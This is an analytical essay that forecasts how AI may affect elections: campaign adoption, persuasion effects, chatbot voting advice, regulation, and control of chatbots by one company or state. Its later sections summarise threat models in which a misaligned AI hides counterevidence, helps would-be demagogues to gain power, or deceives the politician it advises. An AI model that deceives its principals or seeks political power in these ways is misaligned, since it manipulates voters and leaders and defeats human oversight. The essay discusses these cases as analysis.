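**AI agents that talk to voters.** None of the seven past technologies became routine within six years, and only radio did within eight. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short run of failures doesn't imply success is impossible. If we count from ChatGPT's release, the rule gives these agents a 1/9 (11 percent) chance of becoming routine by 2028 and a 2/9 (22 percent) chance by 2030.

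The forecasts are higher because campaigns already pay for mass texting, and an AI texting agent is a small addition to it. CBS News reported that a growing number of campaigns were trying such agents in 2026. But nobody has shown that the texts win votes, many Democrats are wary of AI, and AI phone calls to mobiles require prior consent.

**Effect on votes.** An average effect of 2 points from AI would be well above the 0.58 points for calls and visits in the first table.

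The average effect across everyone a campaign messages will be much smaller, because most people won't reply. If 5 percent hold a conversation and it moves them by 1 point, the average is 0.05 points. Reaching half a point would take something like a 20 percent response rate and a 2.5-point effect on those who respond. Both forecasts refer to the combined result of randomised field trials, so they can be tested only if somebody runs those trials.

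**American rules.** More than three and a half years have passed since the first major-party AI ad in April 2023. Radio had a federal rule by that age, so it can't help predict how much longer AI will go without one. None of the other six technologies got a federal rule in its first eight years, so the small-sample rule gives AI a (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 12 percent, chance of getting one by either date.

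The 2030 forecast is higher because a new president will take office in January 2029. State laws could also lead companies to ask for one national standard. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with a law on AI media that applies to political advertising. The prospects before 2029 are poor. AI companies have reportedly put $100 million into preventing regulation, and *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* describes the Trump administration as receptive to these companies.

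The EU already has binding rules on political ads and on manipulative AI, and there is a 90 to 97 percent chance that both remain in force in November 2030. The AI Act's ban on manipulation took about four years to go from proposal to effect. At that pace, the EU would have to propose a new rule on chatbots in elections almost immediately for it to be in force by November 2030.

### Conversation is an old technique

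Schneier and Sanders think the unfulfilled promise of Obama's campaign was a two-way conversation with millions of voters, which chatbots might make possible. Their best example is Anno Takahiro, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, whose AI avatar answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth out of 56 candidates and later won a seat in Japan's upper house.

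Canvassers and telephone callers hold conversations, as AI does, but they rarely change votes late in a general election. Conversation alone is therefore no reason to exclude AI from the reference class. AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders came mostly from supplying more information, which helps only if people are willing to read it.

Attention was scarce even for Anno. Fewer than one in a thousand of Tokyo's more than 11 million voters asked his avatar a question, though many more may have watched. Competition will also reduce any advantage, since an opponent can buy a similar agent. People may also start ignoring texts from unknown numbers, as many already ignore calls.

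The shift of almost 4 points in the chatbot experiments on the American presidential race still justifies adding about 5 percentage points to the chance of a 2-point effect among people who hold a conversation. The forecast for everyone messaged should stay the same, because the experiments paid people to take part.

### Cheap messages and limited attention

AI makes political messages much cheaper to produce. Xinhua quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, as saying that information operations of a quality "impossible in 2016" now cost very little. The Republican firm Push Digital uses AI to produce hundreds of versions of an ad. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, says AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third.

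Cheaper production doesn't give voters more time to read. Suppose a voter reads three political texts a week, chosen at random from those that arrive. If each party sends five, each gets an average of 1.5 read. If AI lets both send 50, each still gets 1.5. But if only one party increases its output, it gets about 2.7 of the three:

3 × 50/55 = 2.7

Low costs therefore matter most when one side adopts first. Past campaigns had similar imbalances. In the Niskanen Center's *How the campaigns battle for electoral college victory*, a researcher says campaign effects might have been larger before 1976 because one side could heavily outspend the other on television. Richard Nixon did so against George McGovern in 1972.

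Neither party has a clear overall lead in AI. Republicans use it more in ads and daily work, but Democrats have invested more in campaign technology. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive fund, reports investing $50 million since 2017. Its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced only one investment since 2022, worth $50,000. Any lead may last an election or two, as the Democrats' digital lead did, but probably won't be permanent.

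The adoption forecasts already account for falling costs, which are no reason to expect a larger effect per voter in national races. They are a reason to expect one in small races, where messages tend to have larger effects and a candidate for school board or state treasurer who could never afford a consultant may be able to afford AI. Hewitt and colleagues found that the gains from testing ads go mainly to campaigns rich enough to show the winning ad widely, so cheap tools will help poorer campaigns only if those campaigns can also reach people. For state and local races, a 5 to 15 percent chance by 2030 of a half-point effect among everyone messaged is more reasonable than the 2 to 5 percent in the table.

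### Voters who ask for advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about an election has already decided to pay attention, so scarce attention is a weaker objection here. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also cites research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5 and 18 percent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. People asked for facts much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for.

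A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible effect. Suppose that 8 percent of voters consult a chatbot, a fifth of them ask for a recommendation, and every chatbot favours the same candidate and wins over a tenth of those who ask:

0.08 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points

That would change the winning margin by 0.32 points if every convert came from the opponent, enough to decide a very close race. But the assumptions are generous. In Anthropic's data, users asked for a recommendation in only about 2 percent of conversations about elections or voting. Competing chatbots are also unlikely to lean equally far towards the same candidate, and users may switch if they notice a bias.

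Chatbots could do harm without being biased or changing anyone's opinion, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots' answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were mostly accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish.

The table's forecasts cover only contact that a campaign starts, so unprompted advice needs its own forecast. There is perhaps a 3 to 8 percent chance that by 2030 chatbots' answers will shift the vote in a competitive national election by a percentage point. On the assumptions above, that shift would require about half of all voters to consult chatbots, six times the 2026 share. Use could grow that fast, but the chatbots would also have to share a strong bias.

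### Control by one company or state

Campaign consultants buy space in media that their opponents can also use, but a company that controls a popular chatbot could favour one side in millions of conversations, and a government could order it to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an assistant can decide which evidence its user sees. It could leave out the best counterarguments without lying. Users would have good reason to trust it, because most of its advice would be right.

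Competition is the main protection. Many consultants use more than one model. Between the AAPC's two surveys, the share using Claude rose from 10 to 42 percent and the share using Gemini from 28 to 51 percent, while the share using ChatGPT stayed at about three quarters. The essay describes rival AIs as only a partial check, because they might cooperate or never see each other's answers. Ordinary users may also stick to one assistant. Still, journalists and opposing campaigns can put the same question to several chatbots and publish the differences.

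History also suggests that controlling information doesn't guarantee votes for the owner. Alfred Hugenberg, who led a nationalist party in Weimar Germany, owned newspapers, a film company and a news agency that supplied much of the provincial press. His party's share of the vote fell from 14 to 7 percent between 1928 and 1933, although his media may have made some readers more receptive to the Nazis.

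Where a government bans rival chatbots, the best comparison is with Nazi radio, which had a persuasion rate of about 10 percent in 1933. If half the public relied on the official chatbot, and half of those users did not already support the government, that rate would produce a gain of about 2.5 points:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

In open markets, deliberate bias by one company should account for only about 1 to 3 percentage points of the 3 to 8 percent forecast for unprompted advice. It is less likely than accidental bias because the company could lose many customers if the bias were exposed.

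### Models that keep improving

The best reason to doubt the base rates, particularly for 2030, is that AI models improve every few months, so evidence about their persuasive power can go out of date before the next election. By contrast, a television spot in 2018 worked in much the same way as one in 1952.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a very capable AI could gain political power by helping ambitious people, since human demagogues have taken over countries without such help. The essay grants that most people with such ambitions fail, but suggests that an AI could back many of them and concentrate on those who made progress. It responds to a friend's view that power is already hotly contested and that societies adapt to new threats. One reader also objected that evolution shaped people to persuade one another far more than to do mathematics, so AI may surpass them at persuasion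 later than at mathematics.

The cases of Lenin and Hitler show that political takeovers are possible, but not how often they succeed. Estimating that requires counting the failed attempts too, just as judging campaign technology requires counting the tools people have forgotten. The evolutionary argument is also weak, because AI has already beaten elite debaters in text. But AI won by writing faster and at greater length, so greater capability may bring smaller gains in real campaigns than in the laboratory, unless it also makes people more willing to listen.

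A trusted AI assistant might mislead the leader it advises. The essay on misaligned AI describes a politician whose AI slowly turns him against a loyal adviser. Reports, emails and colleagues all seem to confirm the AI's accusation, because they depend on the same AI. This scenario assumes that the AI is trying to deceive and that nobody has taken precautions, such as preventing its copies from sharing a memory across government. A forecast of vote share would not capture this kind of influence. Advisers who misled their leaders would be a better reference class for it than the influence industry, but there is no reliable count of how often they succeeded.

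For ordinary campaigns, growing AI capability justifies adding another 5 percentage points for 2028, and 15 for 2030, to the chance of a 2-point effect among people who hold a conversation. With the adjustment for the conversation experiments, the forecast rises to 15–20 percent for 2028 and 25–32 percent for 2030. The chance of a half-point effect among everyone messaged should rise only from 2–5 percent to 5–8 percent by 2030, because a better model still works only if people reply.
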